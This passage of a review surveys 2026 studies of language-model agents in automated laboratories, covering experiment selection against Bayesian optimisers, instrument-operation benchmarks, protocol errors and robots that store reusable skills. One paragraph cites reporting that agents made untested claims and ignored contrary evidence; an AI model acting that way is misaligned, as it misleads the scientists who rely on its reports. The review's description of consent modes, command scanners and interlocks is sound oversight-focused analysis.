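In a test of BORA, Cissé and colleagues gave the o3 hybrid false advice, including that it should add dyes. After 25 experiments it had reached only 7% of the maximum, compared with 37% without the advice. It recovered to 73% by the end, and four of the 20 runs found the best mixture, although one kept adding dyes throughout. The hybrid usually overcame the bad advice as results came in, but its optimiser was also using those results, so the recovery can't be attributed to the language model alone.

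*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from feedback. In its system, a language model proposes hypotheses and a statistical program tests them. Predictions generally improved when the language model received the program's numerical findings.

### Tests against stronger optimisers

Tests on recorded chemical reactions have given conflicting results. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on five datasets with one quantity to optimise. They still recommend Bayesian optimisation when the variables are continuous, there are several goals, or the chemistry is unfamiliar.

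Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reached a less favourable conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. They tested the models on seven recorded datasets covering reactions, proteins, peptides, catalysts and solar-cell molecules. On average, no version of the language models matched the best statistical method, although the models outperformed the statistical methods on the solar-cell and peptide datasets.

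To measure the value of prior knowledge, Akke and colleagues disguised the problems. In one version they replaced the names of chemicals with labels such as "ligand_1". In another they removed the chemistry and asked the model to choose among cars, trees and birds. Knowing the real chemistry was worth about one batch of experiments out of ten, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. Knowledge sometimes hurt performance, as when GPT-5.4 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) in one reaction.

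The models also explored poorly. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but they kept choosing experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues think this could explain why shuffling had no effect in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Shuffling changes the results but leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that stays close to them may make similar choices either way. When Akke and colleagues removed the list and let the model consult a statistical program instead, it explored more, but its scores did not reliably improve.

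Differences between the optimisers probably explain much of the disagreement with BORA. Akke and colleagues mostly used optimisers that other researchers had developed for these very datasets, and compared the language models with whichever selection rule turned out best on each one. A chemist starting on a new reaction wouldn't know which rule to use, so this test may be too hard on language models. The BORA test may be too easy, because it used a standard optimiser with ten variables and only 150 experiments.

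In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give another example of prior knowledge hindering the search for good experiments. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 50 problems using recorded reaction yields. On a scale where 0 is no better than random search and 1 is the best possible yield, the top score was 0.46. In one common type of reaction, the three models with the best overall chemistry scores started with two popular ligands and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which had the highest average yield in most of the tasks. This test had no Bayesian optimiser for comparison.

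Some recent results are discouraging, but *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) reports a positive finding in a study that covers both continuous and discrete problems.

### Knowledge first, statistics later?

A common interpretation is that a language model helps most early on, when there are few results and its knowledge of the field can rule out poor choices, and that a statistical model becomes more useful as data accumulate. If so, the language model should have a larger advantage in well-studied chemistry and when only a few experiments can be run.

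Edwards and colleagues' gene screens support this. The language models found many hits in the early rounds and then levelled off. AssayFormer, a statistical program trained on 1,349 earlier screens, started more slowly but kept improving. After ten rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol had found 4.81 times as many hits as random choice, and AssayFormer 4.83 times as many. The best method used a language model for three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven, and found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice.

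However, AssayFormer had learned from more than a thousand earlier campaigns, and most laboratories don't have nearly that much data. Two optimisers that started from scratch on each screen found only about 2.5 times as many hits as random choice, so the data they gathered within one campaign was not enough for them to catch up with the language models. BORA's o3 also kept its lead when both methods started with 50 results.

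A language model may be more useful for improving the statistical program that predicts results than for choosing each experiment. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5 on 36 datasets of existing protein measurements. They let the model change how the program predicted the quality of protein variants, choose which variants to measure, or do both. Each run began with 96 measurements and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

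| Who improves the program | Who chooses the measurements | Score for finding the best variants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Random choice | 0.349 |
| Nobody | Opus 5 | 0.377 |
| Nobody | A standard statistical rule | 0.383 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.391 |
| Opus 5 | A standard statistical rule | 0.406 |

Opus 5 was no better than the standard rule at choosing measurements, but its changes to the program helped. A single set of recommendations at the start did about as well as repeated revision (0.390 against 0.391). These comparisons were exploratory. The main test, which Zeng and Luo had specified in advance, scored how well the program ranked all the variants. Opus 5 with full control did no better on this test than random changes.

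The evidence favours letting a language model suggest the first experiments in a small campaign in familiar chemistry. The evidence for letting it choose every later experiment is much weaker, especially if a good optimiser is available.

### What a large campaign would need to compare

*When Does Feedback Help?* (2026), a paper on automated experiments with electrical recordings, separates three questions that a campaign report can easily run together. Does feedback change the system's choices? Do those changes improve the outcome? Does the system beat a simpler method that also adapts? A campaign like the one at Ginkgo could answer them by running five methods side by side:

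| Method | What a comparison with the first method would show |
|---|---|
| Language model with all the results | – |
| Language model without the results | How much it learns from the experiments |
| A well-tuned Bayesian optimiser | Whether the language model beats the standard approach |
| Language model for the first round, then the optimiser | Whether its later choices add anything |
| Random choice among valid recipes | How easy the problem is |

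A fair comparison would give every method the same reagents, extract, DNA and number of wells, preferably on the same plates. If the language model could read an article with a good recipe, the optimiser should start with that recipe too. If people bought a better ingredient halfway through, every method should get it at the same time. The team would also need to choose the measure of success in advance, and retest the winning recipes in tubes without knowing which method had produced them.

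Repeated runs matter because language models sometimes perform much worse than usual. One of BORA's GPT-5 runs ended at 45% of the maximum, about half the usual figure. Cissé and colleagues point out that a single laboratory campaign would probably have missed this kind of failure.

Simulations could catch some problems before anyone uses a robot. In *ChemWorld*, Qiu, Li and Wang (2026) built a simulated laboratory in which researchers can change one hidden chemical law without changing how the task looks to the agent. An agent that relied on textbook knowledge would then do badly, while one that learned from its results could adapt. Qiu and colleagues have not yet used the laboratory to compare agents.

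A project of Ginkgo's size could run the laboratory comparison. Five independent runs per method, each with six rounds of half a plate (39 recipes), would take 75 plates in total, about 16% of the 480 that GPT-5's campaign used. If the runs varied as much as BORA's did, five per method would easily detect a gap like the 48 points between the o3 hybrid and the optimiser alone, but would be far too few to detect the three-point gap between o3 with and without the optimiser.

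## How reliably agents operate instruments and analyse data

Besides choosing a good experiment, a robotic laboratory has to set the instruments, handle the samples and interpret the readings. Recent tests measure some of these abilities separately. Agents now do fairly well at operating simulated instruments through software, but they often misinterpret the data they collect. They have also written many protocols that a real laboratory couldn't use. A robot arm may also drop an object even when the model has chosen the right one.

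Most of these tests use simulations or recorded data. Qiu and colleagues point out that limited samples, limited instrument access and slow experiments make it hard to repeat a physical test many times under matched conditions.

### Operating an instrument and interpreting its data

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), Cai, Cheng and colleagues tested how well agents operate instruments and analyse data in experiments from condensed-matter physics, which studies solids such as superconductors and magnets. They built InstrMCP, which connects agents to instruments through the Model Context Protocol, and Q-DevBench, a benchmark of 37 tasks based on real measurements. Eighteen tasks are about how electricity flows through materials, 17 are about images from scanning microscopes, and two are about calibration or choosing between physical models.

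In one imaging task, the agent scans a chromium oxide surface, counts its terraces and measures the height of the steps between them. The expected answer is nine terraces separated by steps of about 0.454 nanometres. In another task, the agent looks for a particular kind of superconducting transition. It passes a current *I* through the sample at several temperatures, records the voltage *V*, and fits the formula

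V = cI<sup>a</sup>

The transition occurs at the temperature where the exponent *a* equals 3. If the fits give an exponent of 3.4 at 2.2 kelvin and 2.6 at 2.4 kelvin, the transition is at about 2.3 kelvin. An agent could take every reading correctly and still report the wrong temperature, for example by fitting data taken at currents so high that they destroy the superconductivity.

#### Virtual instruments and the consent step

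The physicists who contributed tasks also supplied recorded measurements. Software turned each set of recordings into a virtual instrument that accepted the same commands as a real one and estimated values between the recorded points. If the recorded resistance was 50 ohms at a magnetic field of 1.0 tesla and 60 ohms at 1.2 tesla, an agent that set the field to 1.1 tesla would read 55 ohms. The benchmark blocked access to the data files, so the agents had to decide what to measure.

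InstrMCP has three modes. In the safest, an agent can only read settings, saved data and the shared notebook, a document that holds code, results and comments. In the second, it can also write and run code, which lets it change settings and start measurements, but the experimenter must approve each request in a dialog box. The third mode approves every request automatically. In every mode, a separate program scans the code for dangerous commands, although Cai and colleagues warn that a determined user could bypass this check.

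The benchmark used the automatic mode, so its results apply to agents working alone. They don't measure how often an experimenter would notice a bad command.

#### Grading by language models

Each task has a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. For every run, GPT-5.2 first reviewed the agent's code and the order of its actions, then gave a score from 0 to 4, where 2 means partial credit with significant gaps. The team removed any information that identified the agent.

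To check the scores, the team had GPT-5.4 repeat the second stage for 207 runs. The two graders gave the same score in 79% of cases and differed by more than one point only once. However, GPT-5.4 worked from GPT-5.2's reviews, so it could have repeated any mistakes in them. The team has not yet compared the grades with those of human experts on a large scale. Both graders and the models in half of the configurations tested were from OpenAI, but an Anthropic model still came first.

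#### The gap between measurement and analysis

The team ran ten configurations five times each on every task, for a total of 1,850 runs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-codex-max, GPT-5.2-codex and GPT-5.3-codex. Two of the OpenAI models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model ran in its own company's coding harness, so each score is for a combination of model and harness.

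The average score was 1.89 out of 4. Opus 4.6 scored 2.22, GPT-5.3-codex scored 2.19, and Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.52. Most of the differences between configurations ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues then split the rubric items into measurement and analysis. Measurement items covered finding the instruments, setting up and running measurements, and making basic plots. Analysis items covered extracting quantities, choosing formulas and explaining the physics. Depending on the configuration, agents met 70% to 83% of the measurement items but only 28% to 46% of the analysis items. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of what the grader found missing, compared with about 36% for mistakes in quantitative analysis.

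Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the items, since producing a plot is easier than extracting the right number from it. About three-quarters of the items concerned analysis, which lowered the overall scores.

Scores depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The team had a language-model pipeline generate 47 more tasks from published papers and their data, and an expert reviewed them. On these, nine of the configurations averaged 3.07, compared with 1.88 on the original tasks. The generated tasks probably required narrower analysis and fewer interdependent judgments. A laboratory that repeats a few routine analyses may therefore get much better results than the original benchmark suggests.

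#### What happened when agents received clean data

The models may have scored low on analysis because they lack the necessary physics knowledge, or because running the experiment interferes with interpreting it. To find out, the team gave nine of the configurations a file of reference data and asked only for the analysis. All nine improved, by an average of 26 percentage points. Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79% and GPT-5.3-codex from 44% to 81%. Overall, this closed about two-thirds of the gap between the measurement and analysis scores.

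The best models could therefore do most of the analysis when someone else had collected the data. In the full task, an agent might fail because it measures the wrong range, takes too few points, or loses track of the question after a long series of commands. The analysis-only test can't separate these causes, because the agents had both better data and shorter sessions. In that test, they could also use ordinary file and command-line tools, which the main benchmark's instructions restricted, and the grader did not review their code.

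A useful follow-up would be to give a fresh agent the data that another agent had collected. If the fresh agent did badly, the likely problem would be the data. If it did well, the likely problem would be the long session, and a laboratory could improve its results just by starting a new session for the analysis. AutoLabs splits its work among several agents for a similar reason.

Raising the reasoning effort setting added about 0.1 points for each of the two OpenAI models tested this way, which was within the range of chance. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex both date from early 2026 and already had successors when the study appeared in November, so newer models may do better.

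#### Evidence from other tests

Successful tool calls are weak evidence of a correct result in chemistry too. In *Crucible*, the benchmark with the reaction-yield problems described earlier, Liu and colleagues gave agents 75 chemistry tools, and the agents often submitted chemically invalid results even when the tools had run successfully. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes research in which agents made claims without testing them and ignored evidence from the tests they did run.

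Mandal, Soni and colleagues developed AILA, an agent that operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. They published their evaluation of AILA in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Zhu and Cai conclude from such work that skill at answering scientific questions doesn't reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory. A high score on a chemistry exam is therefore a poor reason to give a model control of an instrument, although the models AILA used are at least a year old.

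### Writing protocols that a laboratory can run

An agent in Q-DevBench works with a few instruments that are already connected to a sample. In a chemistry laboratory, an agent may have to plan a whole procedure across several workstations, including which container to use at each step.

In *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory* (July 2026), Guo, Sun and colleagues let agents use the workstations of an automated laboratory as callable skills, and experts judged the protocols the agents sent. The experts considered only 24.9% of 607 protocols executable, according to *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper by Xu, Jia and colleagues on a robot arm for laboratory work.

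Xu and colleagues say the agents mainly have trouble respecting constraints on vessels, volumes and safety. For example, an agent might send a flask to a machine that holds only vials, plan to put 12 millilitres into a 10-millilitre vial, or heat a sealed container. An ordinary program can catch the first two mistakes if the laboratory has recorded what each machine and vessel can hold. The third is harder to catch because the danger depends on how the container's contents behave when heated.

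The result is a serious warning about letting agents combine equipment freely. It is less useful for estimating what the best current models can do, because the summary by Xu and colleagues doesn't identify the models. The success rate also depends heavily on the task and on the help an agent receives. The agent in the Experiment Orchestration System wrote correct colour-mixing protocols in 97% of trials when it had a full list of the devices and a validation program that reported the errors in its protocols.

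To make protocols more reliable, some builders use fixed rules to translate a language model's text into device commands. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026) recommends this because a language model can't guarantee that its own output will run. AutoLabs uses fixed rules for its final file conversion. Such rules can prevent commands that the equipment doesn't recognise, but they won't correct a bad plan.

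Another approach is to return errors to the model and let it try again. *PRISM* (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote liquid-handling steps for copying DNA and for staining cells. Each had up to three rounds of correction before the researchers recorded a failure. A biologist reviewed the results for copying DNA, and the researchers validated them on their robots. A test like this measures the model and its error checker together, so a laboratory with a weaker checker should expect more failures.

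### Handling objects

A robot arm adds more ways to fail, because each action can leave the bench in an unexpected state. *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated weighing task to test how robots respond to such changes. An object of unknown mass sits on a balance, and the arm has to bring the reading to a target by adding a weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the balance reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the arm should add the 50-gram weight. It must then release the weight, and the reading must stay within 1 gram of the target for three seconds.

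The team tested two vision-language-action models from 2025, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, and a system driven by an unspecified version of GPT. It trained each vision-language-action model on 180 demonstrations of the task.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-driven system | 10 | 100% | 80% | About 30 minutes of computing and 50 seconds of movement |
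| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% | 136 seconds |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% | 87 seconds |

Picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time, so the two trained models gave no sign of using the balance reading. They had learned to move a weight but not which one to move, and they tended to repeat the same choice when the required weight changed. In one trial, when the balance was 10 grams short of the target, π0.5 successfully transferred the 100-gram weight.

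The GPT-driven system always chose correctly, but it failed to complete two of the ten trials. The team links the failures to grips that let the weight slip or fall. Eight completions in ten trials are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The conditions also differed from those for the other two models, so the table is not a direct comparison.

The computing time may be a bigger obstacle than the dropped weights. At about half an hour per trial, the system could make fewer than 50 weighings a day. The simulator paused while the model was computing, but in a real laboratory a reaction would continue and a hot plate would stay on, so a correct decision could come too late to be useful.

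A robot that performs individual skills reliably can still fail often at long procedures. In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 robot skills 50 times each. Success rates ranged from 84% to 100%, and 17 of the skills never failed. But when the robot combined skills into longer tasks, it completed 66% of its attempts at 20 steps and 58% at 31 steps, even with the chance to recover from mistakes. If failures at different steps were independent, those rates would correspond to roughly 98% success per step.

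### What the simulations leave out

Q-DevBench's virtual instruments are more predictable than real ones. Readings from a real instrument may drift, and some materials show hysteresis, meaning their response depends on earlier settings as well as the current one. A physicist therefore has to decide how long to wait after changing a setting, how many readings to average and how closely to space the measurements. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests little of this judgment.

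The simulation also doesn't count the time measurements take. An agent gets no credit for choosing a quick measurement over a slow one that gives the same information, although the difference could be hours on a shared instrument. The team left out risky operations such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, the device that keeps a sample extremely cold. It says these would need safety interlocks as well as the experimenter's approval.

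The 70% to 83% figures for measurement are therefore probably higher than agents would achieve working unattended on real equipment. The AI X-ray scientist did handle a malfunctioning motor when tested on a real instrument, but only in one alignment task.

According to *Self-Building Labs* (2026), errors in calibration and modelling limit how well a workflow transfers directly from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, to the real one. When the paper's agent operated a drawer, it used observations from physical trials to correct both the simulated drawer and its own sequence of actions. *Labference* includes recordings of a physical arm, but all of its scored trials were simulated.

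In one respect, Q-DevBench may underestimate what an agent could do in practice. InstrMCP lets agents save the tools they write and reuse them in later sessions, but the benchmark deleted these tools before each task to keep the runs independent.

### Why a tightly constrained campaign can have few errors

Only two of the 480 plates in GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo had fundamental design flaws, whereas experts rejected three-quarters of the protocols in the stress test. These results differ mainly because Ginkgo's schema rejected invalid designs before any plates were made from them.

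The effect of such a check is easy to calculate. Let *v* be the share of designs that are sound, and *m* the share of unsound designs that the check misses. If the check accepts every sound design, the share of accepted designs that are flawed is

f = (1 − v)m / [v + (1 − v)m]

Suppose 24.9% of designs are sound, as in the stress test. If a check catches 99% of the unsound designs, 2.9% of the accepted ones would be flawed. If it catches 90%, 23% would be. The same agent could therefore look reliable in one laboratory and unreliable in another, depending on how well each laboratory checks designs.

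Nearly perfect checks are much easier to build for some tasks than for others. A program can add up the volumes in a well and compare the total with a limit, but no simple rule determines which physical formula an agent should apply to an unfamiliar material.

The work itself also differed:

| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Agents in Q-DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produced | Mainly volumes of listed reagents | Measurement code and a conclusion about the physics |
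| How readings became results | Software converted brightness into grams of protein | The agent chose and carried out the analysis |
| What counted against it | A fundamental flaw in the design of a plate | Any missing or incorrect part of the answer |

GPT-5 analysed the results before designing new plates and may have drawn wrong conclusions from them. Those mistakes could have led to poor recipes but would not have counted as flawed plates. A poor recipe also did little harm, because it used only a few wells and the team kept the best of thousands of recipes. In Q-DevBench, by contrast, a wrong conclusion is usually the final answer.

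Other laboratories can limit agents in a similar way. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent selects and interprets measurements within approved limits, while the laboratory's software controls the instruments and experimental records. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures and protected by interlocks may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

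Such limits are better at preventing damage to equipment than at preventing wrong conclusions. An agent that keeps every setting within its permitted range can still apply the wrong formula without the safety checks detecting the error. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend that laboratories use current agents to help take measurements, with people overseeing the interpretation.

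## Laboratory systems that learn from their own experiments

Most of the agents described so far start each task with the same programs they had for the last one. In 2026 several groups built laboratory robots whose agents save programs, settings or advice and reuse them. LabApprentice, the most thoroughly tested, needed 22% to 59% less time by the last run of each task it repeated, although the researchers ran each condition only once. Some companies plan to go further and train language models on laboratory results, but no published test of this is known.

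### LabApprentice

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame described LabApprentice, which consists of a robot arm, ordinary laboratory instruments, and a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The model's weights stay fixed. Each run is a new session, and the agent's only memory of earlier runs is a skill store, which holds programs, written instructions, notes, and dated records of where things are on the bench. The agent reads the store at the start of a run and writes any program it needs that isn't there. Before finishing, it saves what the next run should reuse.

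The researchers supplied the rest of the harness, including three written skills and a program that checks every arm movement. This program blocks movements that are too fast, exceed the joints' limits or would hit a listed obstacle. The agent has to list the obstacles itself, so the program can't stop the arm from hitting a beaker that the agent hasn't listed.

#### Recording a claim before reading the instrument

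When a long experiment fails, the final measurement often doesn't show which step went wrong. Small error rates also add up, as they did in BioAgent's longer tasks.

LabApprentice therefore checks each experimental step. After a pour, for example, the agent records a claim that the right amount of water reached the dish. It then reads the balance and records the result, along with whether the step met its criterion. Because the claim comes first, the log shows when the agent was wrong about what had happened. The agent could not change the instruments or the criteria, and after each run a person judged the results using the instrument records and the agent's checks. Xu and colleagues did not test the system without this checking rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

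The researchers used every instrument without modifying it. The hot plate has no computer interface, so the robot arm turned the knob while a camera read the display.

#### The five tasks

| Task | What the agent had to do | Runs with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Pour | Pour 20 to 30 g of water into a beaker, to within 1 g | 3 |
| Heat | Hold a beaker at 40 or 45 °C for five minutes, then reweigh it | 2 |
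| Split | Pour 3 or 4 g of water into each of two dishes, to within 0.5 g | 5 |
| Calibrate | Write a program for a potentiostat, an electrical measuring instrument, and use it to calibrate two moulds | 3 |
| Hydrogel | Mix, heat and measure a gel that conducts electricity | 1 |

Between runs, the researchers changed the target and usually moved some of the equipment. After the last run of each repeated task, they ran a control in which the agent did the task's second version again with an empty store.

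#### Learning when to stop pouring

Some water keeps arriving in the dish after the arm stops a pour. In the third Split run, the agent measured this at about 0.8 g. The target was 4 g, so if the arm had stopped when the balance read 4 g, the dish would have ended up with 4.8 g, which is outside the permitted range of 3.5 to 4.5 g. The agent stored a rule to stop 0.8 g early:

stopping point = target − late water = 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 g

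None of the first three runs got both dishes within range. In the fourth and fifth runs, the agent filled each dish with a single pour, and all four dishes were within range. The agent revised the margin to 1.2 g in the fifth run. The amount of late water probably depends on how fast the beaker is emptying, so a single stored number may need regular correction.

#### How much time the runs took

The times below, in minutes and seconds, cover the agent's reasoning and programming and the arm's movements, but not instrument readings, heating or waiting for the operator.

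| Task | First run | Last run | Fall | Control | Run that the control repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 21:22 | 8:40 | 59% | 23:12 | 10:15 |
| Heat | 25:07 | 19:37 | 22% | 25:22 | 19:37 |
| Split | 48:23 | 22:17 | 54% | 78:46 | 48:12 (second run), 22:17 (fifth run) |
| Calibrate | 20:14 | 15:27 | 24% | Stopped at 34:06 | 14:44 |

The three controls that finished took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the runs they repeated. The ratio was smallest for Heat and largest for the Split control when compared with the fifth Split run.

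At least 84% of the time saved in each task came from less reasoning and programming. In Pour, the time spent on reasoning and programming fell from 18:17 to 6:06, while the time spent on the arm's movements fell only from 3:05 to 2:34. The cost of using the model fell from $8.79 to $2.30.

A chemist waiting for the result might see a smaller gain. The first Heat run took 35:39 from start to finish, and the second took 36:52, including about four minutes waiting for the operator after a fault. The control took 35:38. Most tasks also left little room for better results, because every Pour and Heat run, including the controls, met all its criteria. Only Split clearly became more accurate.

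#### The hydrogel run

The last task combined the other four. The agent mixed a conductive polymer with the ingredients of a gel, poured the mixture into two moulds, heated them for two hours at 60 °C and measured the gels' conductivity. It ran 13 of the 14 programs in the store, including the pouring program from Pour, the knob program from Heat, the dish-handling program from Split and the measurement program from Calibrate. For the measurement program, the agent had read the manufacturer's help files and example script because the harness contained no code for the potentiostat.

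The run took 3 hours 39 minutes, excluding waits for the operator, and met all eight criteria. At one point, a lid that the agent had recorded as in the gripper was missing from its mould. The agent used the camera images to find the lid on the bench, picked it up again and tested its grip before continuing.

The agent's two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel the researchers made by hand measured 0.71. All three are within the published range for similar gels. But the agent's gels differed by 58% even though they came from the same mixture, so the match between one of them and a single handmade gel is weak evidence that the agent's gels are as good as handmade ones. The run shows that programs written for separate tasks can work together, but not how much time they saved, because the researchers skipped the control to save materials.

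#### How strong is the evidence?

Xu and colleagues ran each condition once, so luck could explain some of the differences. The first Pour run and its control both started with an empty store and took 21:22 and 23:12. This 9% difference gives a rough idea of the normal variation, although the targets differed. The ratios of 2.3 for Pour and 3.5 for Split are far larger than this variation. The result for Heat is less certain because it depends on a difference of less than six minutes between two runs.

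The controls also came last, so any change in the arm, the bench or the speed of the model in the meantime would look like an effect of the store. Alternating controls with runs that use the store would avoid this problem. For Pour, ten more of each would take about six hours and cost roughly $110 in model use.

The control run for Calibrate cracked a mould, and the operator stopped it before the agent had taken either measurement. The researchers left this run out of their ratios. Excluding it didn't exaggerate the benefit of the store, because the control had already taken more than twice as long as the run it repeated. But without it, there is no valid comparison for the 24% fall in Calibrate.

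Between runs, the researchers also edited the store, correcting notes, layout files, two program descriptions and one written skill, though they changed no programs. The controls started without these corrections, so part of the saving may be due to the researchers' edits.

All the runs took place on one bench with one operator and one model. A store full of bench positions might help less in another laboratory. Xu and colleagues calculate that the types of operation in the five tasks make up 55% to 63% of those in three collections of laboratory procedures, but the categories are broad. "Transfer", for instance, includes pipetting, whereas LabApprentice only poured.

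Evidence from outside the laboratory somewhat supports the main finding. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which another robot succeeded in seven of nine trials with its stored lessons and in three when they were removed.

#### Is the improvement recursive?

Xu and colleagues call the improvement recursive because the agent uses stored programs to build new ones. For example, the dish-handling program from Split imports code from a route planner that the agent wrote for Pour.

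The first Split run suggests that older programs can help with a new task. The agent had programs from Pour and Heat but no experience of Split, and it took 48:23. The control, which had no stored programs, took 78:46 with slightly different targets. The second Split run took 48:12, so experience from the first saved almost no additional time on that run. The first Heat run showed no similar benefit, since it had the programs from Pour but took about as long as its control.

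This does not show that the system became better at improving itself. The same model followed the same kind of instructions when it decided what to save, and nobody tested whether an agent learns a new task faster with a full store than with an empty one. The percentage decreases also did not grow from task to task, although the tasks are too different for that comparison to be strong evidence.

### Other laboratory robots with a memory

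#### LabEvolver

LabEvolver (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) learns how best to use skills that people designed, whereas LabApprentice's agent writes its own programs. LabEvolver's robot arm has 11 types of action and a set of safety rules. One rule stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while holding a test tube.

After each trial, the system saves settings that worked, useful strategies, and explanations of any actions that the safety rules blocked. For example, if a solution starts at pH 7.74 and the target is around 5, one strategy is to add about 8 g of acid before measuring again. Before a new trial, the system retrieves the entries that best match its goal and starting conditions. It merges similar entries and gradually deletes those that don't contribute to later successes.

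LabEvolver's pouring program already had a setting for how early to stop, so the system only had to find a good value for it. After 40 practice trials with 20 g of water, its average error over three pours was 0.083 g, compared with 0.133 g over three pours for a hand-tuned program. The system then tuned its settings for water, sugar solution and olive oil at several target weights, and 41 of 43 test pours were within 0.2 g of the target.

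Wang and colleagues also had the arm bring a solution to pH 5 with and without stored experience:

| Model | Time without experience | Time with experience | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,311 seconds | 609 seconds | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 872 seconds | 652 seconds | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,317 seconds | 1,145 seconds | 13% |

Most of the average gain came from Qwen, which had 15 actions blocked in its run without experience. Stored experience may therefore matter less as models get better at planning, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

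A harder test required reaching a target pH and a target electrical conductivity at the same time. The arm needed 11 additions of liquid instead of 21 and took 55% less time when it had experience from other targets but none from this one. This is better evidence of transfer than improvement on a repeated task, because the system could not look up what had worked for this target.

#### WetRobo

*WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) tested a kit that lets a coding agent adapt a robot arm to a biology laboratory. People wrote the basic control code and a file of rules, and recorded 15 demonstrations of each task. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote programs to lift the lid of a Petri dish, remove a bottle cap and open an incubator door.

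The agent kept its programs and reused parts of them, such as the camera code from the Petri dish task. Xu and colleagues report that in one laboratory it opened the incubator door after 2 hours 40 minutes, then repeated the task in 3 minutes 27 seconds. The repeat took place in the same setting, so it doesn't show whether the program would work if someone moved the incubator. In a second laboratory, the agent stopped before touching the door because it couldn't align the arm reliably. There was also no control run in which the agent worked without the earlier programs.

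The bottle cap task is the only one that the agent completed in both laboratories, and it wrote a different program for each. In one laboratory the gripper could measure force, so the agent used force to check its grip. The other gripper couldn't, so the agent relied on images and on how far the jaws had closed.

For comparison, Oikawa and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on 25 demonstrations from the first laboratory. The model removed the cap there but failed in the second laboratory. The comparison favored the agent, which spent 49 minutes adapting to the second laboratory before its first successful grasp, while the model had no chance to adapt. The result therefore supports adapting on site, whatever the method.

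#### Agents that learn from people's corrections

*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that were taught to use an X-ray instrument and a robot that makes polymer films, both at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When a person corrects the agent, a second agent decides whether the advice is worth keeping. If so, the system saves the advice with the task it applies to and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. People wrote the basic instrument commands and supplied the advice.

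Corrections improved the performance of every model tested on the film-making robot. The hardest task was to find the best conditions in a scientific paper and then make a film, from picking up the glass to spreading the liquid. The researchers tested the agents on the same basic tasks before and after the corrections, so the gains are weak evidence that the agents could handle new tasks.

The corrections helped much less when the agent had to find a particle in an X-ray image. A stored note can supply the right command but can't make up for misreading the scale on an image. The models included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5, and newer ones may read images better. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends AI assistants for limited technical work at such facilities, including set-up, calibration and recovery from familiar faults.

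*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes another agent, which learned from people how to prepare the fine metal tip of a microscope that images surfaces at the scale of atoms. After this guided training, it produced usable tips in two runs with no human input beyond a starting prompt. In other cases it failed to identify why something had gone wrong and needed information or physical help from a person.

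#### What each system keeps

| System | What it keeps | What people wrote | Comparison without the stored material |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabApprentice | Programs, instructions, notes and bench positions | Movement checks, three starting skills and corrections to the store's text | One control for each of four tasks, of which three finished |
| LabEvolver | Settings, strategies and explanations of blocked actions | Robot skills and safety rules | Yes, for adjusting pH and conductivity |
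| WetRobo | Programs | Basic control code, rules and demonstrations | None |
| Argonne's agents | Advice from people | Instrument commands and the advice itself | Yes, with four trials per task on the X-ray instrument |

These systems also face the trade-off between tight and loose constraints. LabApprentice's agent could write a program for an instrument that its harness didn't support, whereas Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LabEvolver's fixed skills and safety rules may prevent it from adapting to new operations and new kinds of failure.

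### Self-Building Labs

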